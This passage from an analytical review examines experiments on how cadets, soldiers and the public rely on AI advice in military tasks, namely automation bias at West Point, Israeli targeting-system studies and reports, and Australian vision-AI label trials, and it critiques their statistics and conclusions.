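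The falling end of the curve is also less certain than the rising end. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on AI background, and nobody scored above 0.9. The published coefficients produce the figure of 16% only for a score of 1, which no participant had. For a score of 0.86, the highest in the summary table, they give about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. They also place the peak at about 0.42, although in the raw data switching peaked near the average score of 0.22. The raw rates do decline among people with higher scores, so the fall may well be real, but its size depends heavily on the curve that the researchers chose to fit. (The coefficients are those of the 2023 preprint. The journal version, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, came out the following year.)

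Participants who got every practice picture wrong later switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence because participants saw their results as they went along. But the score also measures ability, and the study cannot separate the two.

The label had smaller effects. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points overall. The description mattered mainly to people with above-average general trust in AI, while those with less trust switched about as often for a tested AI as for an untested one. People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was fully tested, but more often for the AI when testing was still under way. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people prefer advice from an AI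 still in development to advice from a person still in training.

The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The participants had clear pictures, unlimited time and immediate feedback, so many of them either did not understand the task or did not try very hard. A person who is guessing has no judgement of their own to give up, so it is hard to say what "too much" reliance would mean for them.

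### The cadets' results

For the West Point study, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Of these, 236 completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups were about 22 years old on average.

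The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did. The percentages below show how often each group changed their answers under each description of the adviser.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

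These figures are better for comparing conditions than for judging how often people switch, because the paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public.

The cadets made almost no distinction between an AI and a human analyst, so there is little sign that they favoured or avoided AI as such. Bad advice from a person might have misled them about as often. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as tested as for an untested one, while the public hardly reacted to the stated testing.

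Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible outside the laboratory, but it could not have helped in this experiment, because the tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others. The result shows that cadets pay attention to what they are told about a system's testing, which would help them if the description were true but mislead them if a manufacturer had exaggerated.

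To measure automation bias, the researchers counted the trials in which a participant switched to a wrong AI recommendation, using only the easier rounds with AI advice. This happened in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the public's. A second analysis included only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. The rates were then 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' rate is imprecise because they made only 20 of these errors, but the two intervals do not overlap.

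The researchers defined algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice. They expected cadets to show less of it than the public, but found it in 44.4% of cadet trials and 45.1% of public trials. They concluded that whatever protects cadets against bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

### What the percentages are percentages of

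The published West Point percentages appear to use a much larger total than the overreliance and underreliance rates, which leave out cases where the participant and the AI agreed. Each participant had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. The reported totals, 516 and 1,592, are so close to these numbers that they must include nearly all the easier trials with AI advice, whether or not the advice disagreed with the participant.

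The sample screen in the appendix shows that agreement occurred. The participant has already answered "friendly", and the human analyst also identifies the aircraft as friendly. The appendix does not make clear how the researchers treated such cases.

The next table shows what the totals imply, assuming that exactly half of the advice was wrong, as the design intended, and that first answers were right as often as during practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public).

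| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| First answer right, advice wrong (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Switched to wrong advice (reported) | 20 | 143 |
| First answer wrong, advice right (estimate) | 59 | 382 |
| "Algorithm aversion" (reported) | 229 | 718 |

The large total does not weaken the finding on automation bias. Dividing the errors by the number of trials with wrong advice gives 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, in line with the researchers' second analysis. Counting only the trials in which participants were right before they received wrong advice gives an overreliance rate of roughly 10% for cadets and 35% for the public. Cadets were right at first more often and switched to a wrong answer less often, so the published figures probably understate their advantage.

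The study's count of 229 cases of aversion among cadets seems too high. Someone can refuse a correction only if their first answer was wrong, which should have happened in about 59 of the cadet trials with correct advice. For all 229 cases to be refused corrections, the cadets would have had to misidentify the aircraft in almost nine out of ten of the trials with correct advice. They had been right 77% of the time in practice, and even guessing would have made them wrong only half the time. The time limit can hardly explain so large a drop in accuracy. It is much more likely that the researchers counted every trial in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch, including those in which the participant was right from the start and the AI agreed.

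This is an inference from the totals, but it has serious consequences if correct. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score 50% for algorithm aversion, because the advice would be right in half of the trials. The reported 44.4% and 45.1% are both a little below that ceiling, as they would be for any group that seldom switched answers. Their similarity is therefore not evidence about whether cadets and the public are equally averse. It also doesn't show that either group refuses good advice more often than it accepts bad advice. Berger and colleagues found that pattern in other tasks, but this study does not add support for it.

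The cadets may have been the less averse group, as the researchers originally predicted. If 258 cadet trials had correct advice and 229 ended without a switch to it, cadets accepted a correction in the other 29, about half of the estimated 59 in which they needed one. The same calculation for the public gives 78 out of 382, or one in five. These estimates are fragile. If ten fewer trials had happened to have correct advice, the cadets' 29 would shrink to 19. The cadets also probably made more mistakes against the clock than in practice, so they may have needed more than 59 corrections. The researchers could settle the question by counting, in their raw data, only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer.

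### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, helped the cadets use the advice appropriately, but say they "cannot definitively prove that within the confines of this paper". The study compared cadets, who had chosen a military academy and been selected by it, with members of the public, and it trained neither group. The groups also differed in many other ways.

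The most obvious difference between the cadets and the public is skill. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, and someone who can recognise an aircraft is more likely to notice wrong advice about it. The researchers controlled for practice scores and found no significant link between those scores and automation bias. Skill may still matter, though, because it affects their measure in two opposite ways that could cancel out. Skilled people resist wrong advice more easily, but they also start with the right answer more often, and only someone who starts with the right answer can be led away from it. Five practice pictures are also a crude measure of ability.

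Some of the gap may come from effort, since cadets answering a request from their course director may well have taken more care. A participant who clicked at random both times would switch from the right answer to the wrong one in 25% of trials with wrong advice, and each switch would count as automation bias. Random clickers would also change about half of their answers overall, whereas the public changed 23% (summary table), so most of them cannot have been clicking at random. But if a quarter of them did and the rest behaved exactly like cadets, the public would still change 23% of their answers, and would show automation bias in 12 or 13% of trials with wrong advice. Careless answers could therefore account for roughly four of the ten percentage points between the groups.

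All the cadets were at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for nationality. The public took the test in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter much, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little.

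That defence works better for the task than for people's attitudes. In 2022, members of the comparison group who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets in 2025, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. This doubt about accuracy could easily make someone slower to accept an AI's correction. It may have come from the cadets' education, or from three years of seeing chatbots make things up, which civilian students had seen as well. Average trust scores were almost equal despite this difference, because cadets were also more excited about AI and less inclined to call it sinister.

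The cadets had much more AI background than the public, with an average score of 0.41 against 0.25, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly. But AI background did not predict automation bias once the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to. This weakens the case that AI lessons caused the difference between the groups, though not the case for other parts of military training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure.

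The researchers' theory allows for another reading, since their analysis looked for a steady rise or fall in errors and could have missed a curve that rises and then falls. They argue that the cadets were further along that curve than the public, and so closer to good calibration. The raw data from 2022 fit this argument, because switching peaked at a score of about 0.22, below the cadets' average. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet at the point where people switch most. The comparison is rough because the later study weighted the parts of the score differently, but it means the Dunning-Kruger pattern does not clearly predict the cadets' low error rate.

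Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further than the researchers did by presenting the effect of training as a result of the study. It also described automation bias as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the study involved no chatbot. The adviser gave a one-line identification, and the experimenters set its error rate in advance. Participants could not question it, ask for reasons or be persuaded by a fluent explanation, so the results may not carry over to the software that many officers now use. Horowitz was more careful in the same article, saying that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' preparation was probably not typical of the American military at present.

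The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Even for simple recommendations, the experiment therefore could not show whether cadets who resisted bad advice would stop checking an aid after months in which it was almost always right.

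## Israeli soldiers and a replica of a targeting system

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. The officers described human checks so brief that they barely counted as checks. Two years later, however, an experiment with Israeli military personnel found that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI than when it came from a person. Both accounts can be true, because the officers were describing what the army asked of them in a war, while the experiment measured what people choose when they are under no pressure to produce targets.

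### Lavender, Gospel and the 20-second check

According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender scored every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. Soldiers then used a second program, Where's Daddy, which alerted them when a suspect had returned home. A separate system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings to strike.

The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes one officer who spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". The original report, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), adds that officers used the 20 seconds to make sure the target was male. They did this although they knew that about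 one identification in ten was wrong. That error rate comes from sources describing an internal assessment, and no outsider has audited it. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The testimony describes something closer to a policy than to automation bias. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer defended this to +972, in words that Common Dreams repeats: "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." That officer did not think Lavender was infallible, but thought that checking junior suspects was not worth the time and manpower.

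At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the list would take nearly 6,200 hours, or just under nine weeks for 20 people working seven hours a day, five days a week. The army could have found 20 reviewers, so the short check looks like a choice about how many wrongful deaths to accept. Training the reviewers to be more sceptical would have done little to change that choice.

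The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. According to their public explanation of June 2024, Gospel only directs analysts towards possible targets, the analysts must then investigate independently, and an authorised officer must approve the result. The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it does not make a person a lawful target.

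The argument resumed in September 2026 with NAZA, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its 24 anonymous insiders include intelligence officers who describe AI-based systems for identifying low-ranking suspects, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the military's response that trained operations and legal officers take part in targeting decisions. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film lacks independent verification and that its 24 witnesses cover different subjects, so they do not all confirm the same claim.

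The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* makes the more specific objection that most of the witnesses prepared intelligence assessments and did not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its team had interviewed more than 100 sources over three years, including senior commanders who took part in authorising strikes (reported in Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*).

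In both accounts, software proposes targets and a person approves them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says the open question is whether anyone vetted the targets between the software's first identification of them and the strike. Someone else might have reviewed a target thoroughly after a 20-second check, or that check might have been the only one. The IDF has described how the procedure should work, while the witnesses have described their own part in it. Neither side has published how often reviewers rejected a recommendation.

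### The two experiments

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tried to measure how military personnel respond to such recommendations. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The replica was much closer to real targeting work than the aircraft outlines used at West Point.

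The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before there were results, leaves open whether soldiers would defer to AI. They might defer because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because AI has limits and it is unclear who is accountable for its mistakes.

The experiments worked as follows:

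1. The participant saw a strike scenario with intelligence on a target. The intelligence came either from the AI system or from human analysts.
2. The scenarios differed in collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians that the strike would probably cause.
3. In the second experiment, the screen also showed three pieces of the source data behind the recommendation.
4. The participant decided whether to approve the strike. The researchers also measured how certain participants were of their decisions.

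The detail about the three pieces of data comes from a reader's comment on Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support*. The post reprinted the abstract, and the comment added notes on the paper's tables and figures.

Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information "eliminated" this gap, but according to the abstract, explanatory features reduced the aversion. The more modest wording is safer because a gap too small for the study to detect could remain.

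According to the reader's notes, approval was also higher among participants who wanted revenge against the adversary, were male or held conservative political views. Technological literacy was related to how confident participants felt in their decisions. The three traits linked to approval seem to concern willingness to strike more than reliance on software. An approval rate therefore reflects both a person's view of the software and their view of the enemy, so a unit whose approvals rise after an attack on its own side does not necessarily trust the software more.

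### How much a lower approval rate can establish

The study's main strength is that it compares sources, because only a comparison with a human source can show aversion in the strict sense. The West Point measure of aversion did not include this comparison.

But the gap between the two approval rates doesn't show whether participants trusted the AI too little or the human officers too much. To tell, one has to know which strikes were right. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed targets are genuine, and that reviewers approve 70 when an officer proposes them and 60 when the AI does. Suspicion of the AI has made them better reviewers if the ten they drop are all mistaken identifications and worse reviewers if all ten are genuine, but the approval rates are the same either way.

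Shereshevsky writes that the study found "no evidence of automation bias", and the abstract presents the results as contrary to widespread fears of it. These claims go further than a comparison of human and AI sources allows, because people can rely too much on an AI while relying even more on humans. If participants approved 95% of an officer's targets and 88% of the AI's, the study would show aversion to the AI, although a critic would say both groups approved targets with too little scrutiny. We can't rule this out from the abstract and Shereshevsky's essay, which give the direction of the gap but not the approval rates. The West Point experiment was a better test for over-reliance because Kahn and colleagues had participants' first answers for comparison and knew which answers were correct.

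The stronger preference for humans at high collateral damage may look like a moral objection to letting machines decide who dies. It could also come from an ordinary difference in trust. Imagine a reviewer who approves a strike when

p × V > H

where p is the chance that the target is genuine, V is the military value of hitting it, and H is the weight the reviewer gives to the expected civilian harm. (The law on proportionality contains no such formula.) The reviewer therefore needs p to be greater than H/V. Say that they put p at 0.9 for an officer's identification and 0.8 for the AI's. When H/V is 0.5, they approve both. When it rises to 0.85, they approve only the officer's. Their trust in the AI has not changed, but a difference that had no effect on the easy decision now settles the hard one.

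This account would explain why detail narrows the gap. Participants who see the evidence can judge p directly instead of guessing it from the source's reputation, so the source matters less. Gospel reportedly gives no reasons for its selections, and *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this is unlikely to make commanders less apprehensive about the system. If the reports are accurate, the first experiment resembles the real system more than the second does.

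The second finding seems to compare an experiment that included the extra data with one that didn't. Unless the researchers also assigned the data at random within an experiment, some of the change could come from differences between the two groups of participants. The gap could also have closed because people approved more of the AI's strikes, fewer of the officers', or both, and these results would have very different consequences for civilians.

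Evidence on a screen can also mislead. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch examined military publications in 2024 and found methods that could link a person to an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. Civilians in Gaza might well show the same pattern, because the war has repeatedly displaced people. Seeing "changed phone three times" beside a name may therefore give a reviewer a bad reason to approve the target. The other experiments on explanations address whether these help people reject wrong advice or merely make them more comfortable with all advice.

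### From the experiment to a strike cell

Participants in *Black Box Warfare* knew that researchers were studying them, and one of Schneier's readers asked whether this changed their behaviour. The charge of rubber-stamping was already well known, and soldiers who had heard it may have taken more care over an AI's target in front of a researcher. But approving a strike in an experiment kills nobody, which could have made participants readier to approve.

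The artificial setting matters less for the gap than for the rates themselves, since the AI and human scenarios were equally artificial. A greater problem is that the experiment left out the conditions that the Lavender witnesses blamed. Participants had no quota, had not just worked an exhausting shift, and had no commander telling them that checking was unnecessary. If soldiers are ordered to adopt the list, those who dislike AI and those who admire it will both approve, and the gap will disappear without any change in their beliefs.

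Staffing differed too. Veterans told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, as reported in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, that the army had brought reservists with no intelligence background into its targeting directorate, where they searched for the most minor suspects. One said that "anyone displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook" could become a target. The experiment does not show how people like these behave after several weeks of such work, or how sceptical a reviewer remains after hundreds of recommendations have gone through without visible trouble. Shereshevsky himself calls it "a single study with clear limitations".

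Still, the soldiers in this large sample preferred humans to AI, which counts against the assumption in much legal and ethical writing on targeting that people will defer to AI. A course that taught such soldiers only to distrust AI may address a problem they don't have.

### More targets and less restraint

Shereshevsky considers another danger more profound, and it can arise even if no one defers to a machine. His argument is theoretical, and he developed it with the legal scholar Yuval Shany.

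International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids some attacks, such as intentional attacks on civilians, but does not oblige an army to strike every lawful target. Armies usually strike far fewer targets than they lawfully could, because they have moral scruples, because a strike would not serve their purposes, or because they cannot find and process enough targets. Software weakens the last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, and an AI system 50 in a day. With more targets available, an army may strike more of those the law allows, and the total destruction may be far greater than before even if each strike is lawful.

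Aversion to AI would do little to prevent this. With the figures from the illustration, human analysts supply 100 targets a year and the system 18,250. Suppose that reviewers approve 90% of the human targets and, being suspicious of AI, only 45% of the system's. They approve 90 strikes in the first case and about 8,200 in the second. To keep the number at 90, they would have to reject more than 99% of what the system proposed. (Real armies would run short of aircraft and bombs first, but those limits have nothing to do with anyone's judgement.)

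The real figures are of a similar order, but harder to interpret than they look. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that Gaza target production rose from 50 a year to 100 in a single day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* puts the increase at 72,900% if the daily rate lasted all year, and warns that this measures targets produced, not strikes. The annual figure is also unreliable because it extrapolates from one day in the middle of an operation.

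Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes a similar argument about the war that began in October 2023, but he goes much further than Shereshevsky and calls the campaign a genocide that AI made possible. He repeats an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

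Those numbers support a narrower claim than Ben Daniel's. The pace fell after the alleged shortage, from about 750 targets a day in the first two days to about 410 a day in the next 33. New targets seem to have let the army continue at a high rate when its existing list would have run out. This is still the effect Shereshevsky describes, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy.

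The rules on civilian harm reportedly loosened at the same time. A former IDF legal adviser cited by the NZ Herald said the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Fortune (2024), citing the +972 investigation, reports that in the recent war the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. Because a longer list of targets and a higher allowance for each multiply each other's effect, it is hard to say how much of the death toll is due to the software. The IDF says its strikes comply with the law, and told The Jerusalem Post that it had called off legally valid attacks to spare civilians, which would be the kind of restraint Shereshevsky wants to preserve.

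Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to speed on different grounds. It argues that fast, large-scale attacks can make meaningful precautions impossible, and that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification has no excuse for omitting those precautions. By that argument, many of the strikes would be unlawful, and better checking could be a remedy. Shereshevsky's concern would remain even if every check were perfect, so he proposes changes to the law. One proposal would presume that a strike prepared with a DSS is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another would permit such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

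He also leaves open whether an army without such systems would cause much less destruction in a dense city, against an enemy it hates. Netanyahu reportedly replied to his chief of staff, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings," which is a reason to doubt that it would.

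## Australian experiments on lethal-force decisions with AI labels

Vision AI is software that draws a box around each object it detects in a camera picture and labels it, for example as a person, a vehicle or a weapon. It labels objects for a gunner but does not propose targets, unlike the system in the Israeli experiments, where soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested whether such labels change decisions to shoot, in a small pilot in 2023 and a better-controlled experiment in 2024. The labels made no detectable difference in the 2024 experiment, but half of them were wrong, so the cadets who took part had good reason to disregard them.

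### The 2023 pilot

The pilot used Athena AI, a commercial Australian system that also recognises protected symbols, such as the red cross, and people with their hands raised. A poster by Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023), *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, describes the plan. Role players would act out battlefield scenes in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon. An operator elsewhere would watch the labelled picture and decide whether to press a disabled firing button.

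The participants were mainly second- and third-year trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023), they watched recordings of the scenes without AI on the second day of the exercise and with it on the third. Testing the two conditions on different days weakens the comparison, because cadets who came on both days would have practised before they saw the labels, and if different cadets came each day, the two groups may have differed in skill.

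The team presented the pilot's results at a NATO research symposium in October 2024. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels in the pilot seemed to have some influence on moral decisions, and that the team recommended a more rigorous experiment with better control of confounding variables.

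### The 2024 experiment

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give the fullest account of that experiment, which had two rounds, with 54 cadets in August and 27 others in September. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, covers the same experiment. Its 81 participants are the sum of the two rounds, and its statistical results are identical. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* is a short summary of the same experiment.

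Each cadet played a gunner 500 metres away from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, in an area where civilians also carried weapons. The order was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds, aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, which ended the clip. There were two settings:

- A person came out of a cabin, in military or civilian clothing, holding a rifle or a camera with a long lens.
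- A man or a woman walked past a colleague, holding a gun or a phone.

Every combination came in three versions, with a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, which made 24 clips. Each cadet saw 12 of them. The researchers added the labels themselves, imitating Athena's, so they could control when the "AI" was wrong. This design fixed the pilot's main weakness, because each cadet now saw clips with and without labels in the same session, in random order.

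The researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot a person who had a rifle or gun, or held fire on a person who had a camera or phone. The ethical decision therefore amounted to recognising an object.

The first round showed no effect of the labels, and the researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see. They darkened and blurred the footage for the second round.

### How choice modelling works

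The researchers analysed the decisions with choice modelling, a method that began in marketing. An experimenter varies several attributes of a situation, records many choices, and calculates how much each attribute influenced them, which is called its weight. For example, researchers could use the method to measure how much a visible weapon or nearby civilians influence decisions to launch an air strike. In the Australian experiment, the outcome was whether the cadet decided correctly, so a negative weight means that an attribute led to more mistakes.

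Adding up the weights of a clip's attributes gives an estimate of how often cadets would be right about it. The following example uses the first setting in the clear round.

| Part of the clip | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value for any clip | 0.84 |
| The person holds a rifle | +1.72 |
| The person wears military clothing | +0.27 |
| The label is incorrect | −0.14 |
| Total | 2.69 |

A standard formula turns the total into a probability:

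p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.69)) = 0.94

Cadets would therefore make the correct decision, which is to shoot, 94% of the time. If the person holds a camera instead, 1.72 is subtracted rather than added. The total falls to −0.75 and the probability of a correct decision to 32%, so about two thirds of cadets would shoot someone with a camera. In the first case, replacing the incorrect label with a correct one leaves the probability at 94%, and removing the label raises it to 95%.

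A computer finds the weights that best fit all the recorded decisions together. Cadets made far more mistakes with the camera than with the rifle, whatever the clothing or label, so the object has a large weight in the model. They made about as many mistakes with correct labels as with incorrect ones, so the label has a weight near zero.

### Results

The table shows how often cadets decided correctly in each round.

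| Label | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

(The paper gives these as results for the first setting alone. But they average out at the overall rates of 77.6% and 69.4%, and cadets got only 61% right in the first setting of the clear round, so the figures must cover both settings.)

In the clear round, participants made about 216 decisions with each kind of label, and correct labels went with about six more right decisions than incorrect labels. In the blurred round, they made about 108 decisions with each kind, and correct labels went with about three fewer right decisions. The researchers analysed each setting separately in each round, and the labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the four analyses.

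Most of the cadets' mistakes were wrongful shootings, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear round cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. But in their own model, cadets shoot the person with a rifle 94% of the time and hold fire on the person with a camera only 32% of the time. The reported percentages make more sense as shares of the cadets' decisions, with 96.1% of decisions to hold fire correct and 68.9% of shots correct. On this reading, cadets fired in about 68% of clips although only half called for it, and shot nearly four in ten of the people who posed no threat.

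The researchers think the cadets mistook the long lens for a rifle, an error that a correct label should prevent. The cadets were also very confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. This confidence may have given them little reason to consult the labels.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the first setting of the clear round, the estimated difference between correct and incorrect labels was zero. But for the person with the camera, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with a correct label changing the share of right decisions from 32% to anywhere between about 17% and 52%. At 52%, the label would have prevented nearly a third of the shootings of that person.

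With blurred footage in the first setting, a label of either kind may have improved decisions about the rifle. The model's estimates of correct decisions were 87% with an incorrect label, 90% with a correct one and 70% with none. The researchers treat this effect as not significant, but relative to its margin of error it is about as strong as the effect of clothing in the clear round, which they mark as significant. The box around an object may have drawn attention to it even when the words were wrong. However, the four analyses include eight label weights, so one result this strong could easily be due to chance.

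### Advice with no weight

Dobos and colleagues use the result to question whether soldiers take the output of decision-support software into account, as both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume. Optimists expect the software to prevent mistakes and spare civilians. Pessimists expect soldiers to defer to it, blame it when things go wrong and gradually lose the skill of making moral decisions. If soldiers give its advice no weight, as some of the cadets may have done, the advice can't help or mislead them, and they don't lose the skill because they still make the decisions themselves.

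Their argument shows that researchers must establish whether people use advice before predicting its effects. But the experiment is weak evidence that soldiers would disregard a good system, because the advice was right only half the time, as in the West Point experiment. Well-calibrated cadets would give such advice a weight of zero.

The cadets also had little chance to form a good opinion of the software. Before the experiment, the researchers told them that labels could be wrong. Many cadets said afterwards that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about visible errors. If each cadet saw four correct labels, four incorrect ones and four clips without labels, as the balanced design suggests, the first incorrect label would have appeared on average between the second and third clips, after an average of fewer than one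 correct label.

Dobos and colleagues offer two further explanations. People may trust what they see for themselves over second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. They may also prefer familiar methods to new ones, even when they accept that the new ones are at least as accurate. Because every cadet received the warning, the experiment cannot separate its effect from these explanations.

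The type of decision probably also matters. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one, and the AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases. People may be more open to advice about how much risk to civilians is acceptable than about whether an object is a camera, because a sharp enough picture can settle only the latter.

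### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list several other features that may have hidden an effect. The clips reused the same actors, and the enemy was always obvious. Some cadets found the pace too slow to feel urgent, so they had plenty of time to judge for themselves. The session lasted about 20 minutes, too short to produce the fatigue of a long watch. It took place in a laboratory, whereas *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied AI advisers on ethical military decisions in the field. News about AI in Gaza and Ukraine, or about chatbot errors, may have made the cadets suspicious of AI beforehand.

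The blurred round fixed only the visibility problem, and it used a different group of cadets. In the new group, 44% were second-year students and 33% had completed the military ethics course, compared with none and 57% in the first group. These differences may have contributed, along with the blur, to the fall in accuracy from 77.6% to 69.4%.

### Telling ignored labels from rejected ones

A cadet may never look at the labels, may read them and decide they are wrong, or may find that they confirm what the cadet has already seen. All three can lead to exactly the same decisions, and the model gives the labels a weight of zero in each case. People who overlook labels may need a better display or practice in checking it, while those who reject good labels need to learn how often the system is right.

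The researchers asked after each clip how the labels had affected the cadet's decision. The answers suggest that many cadets did notice them.

| Footage and label | Positively | Negatively | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 29.1% | 19.1% | 51.8% |
| Clear, incorrect | 19.4% | 34.2% | 46.4% |
| Blurred, correct | 37.7% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| Blurred, incorrect | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

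(Three of the figures in the last column are what remains after subtracting the other two answers.)

Cadets reported some effect in about half of the clear clips with labels and nearly two thirds of the blurred ones. A cadet who said a label had a bad effect had presumably read it, so cadets did not ignore the labels in every decision. But these answers don't show that the labels changed any decision. A cadet might call a label "negative" because it was distracting, or "positive" because it matched their own judgement. People are also not always aware of what influenced them, and being asked about an effect encourages them to think of one.

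The cadets' comments suggest that they may have considered the labels at first and ignored them after one was wrong. Because the clips came in random order, the researchers could test this with their existing data by comparing the labels' weight before and after each cadet's first incorrect label. If the weight starts above zero and then falls, the cadets learned to disregard the labels. The estimate would be rough because few labels came before the first incorrect one.

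Reaction times could help too. If cadets take longer to shoot when the label contradicts what they see, they must have processed it, even if they then reject it. If labels make no difference to the timing, cadets more likely neglected them. The experiment recorded mouse clicks, but the published analysis covers only whether decisions were correct. Cadets who hold fire never click, so they would have no reaction time. Researchers would also have to measure from the moment the object appears, near the end of the clip. A cadet who fires before then cannot be responding to the object, but the decision would still be scored as correct if the object turned out to be a rifle.

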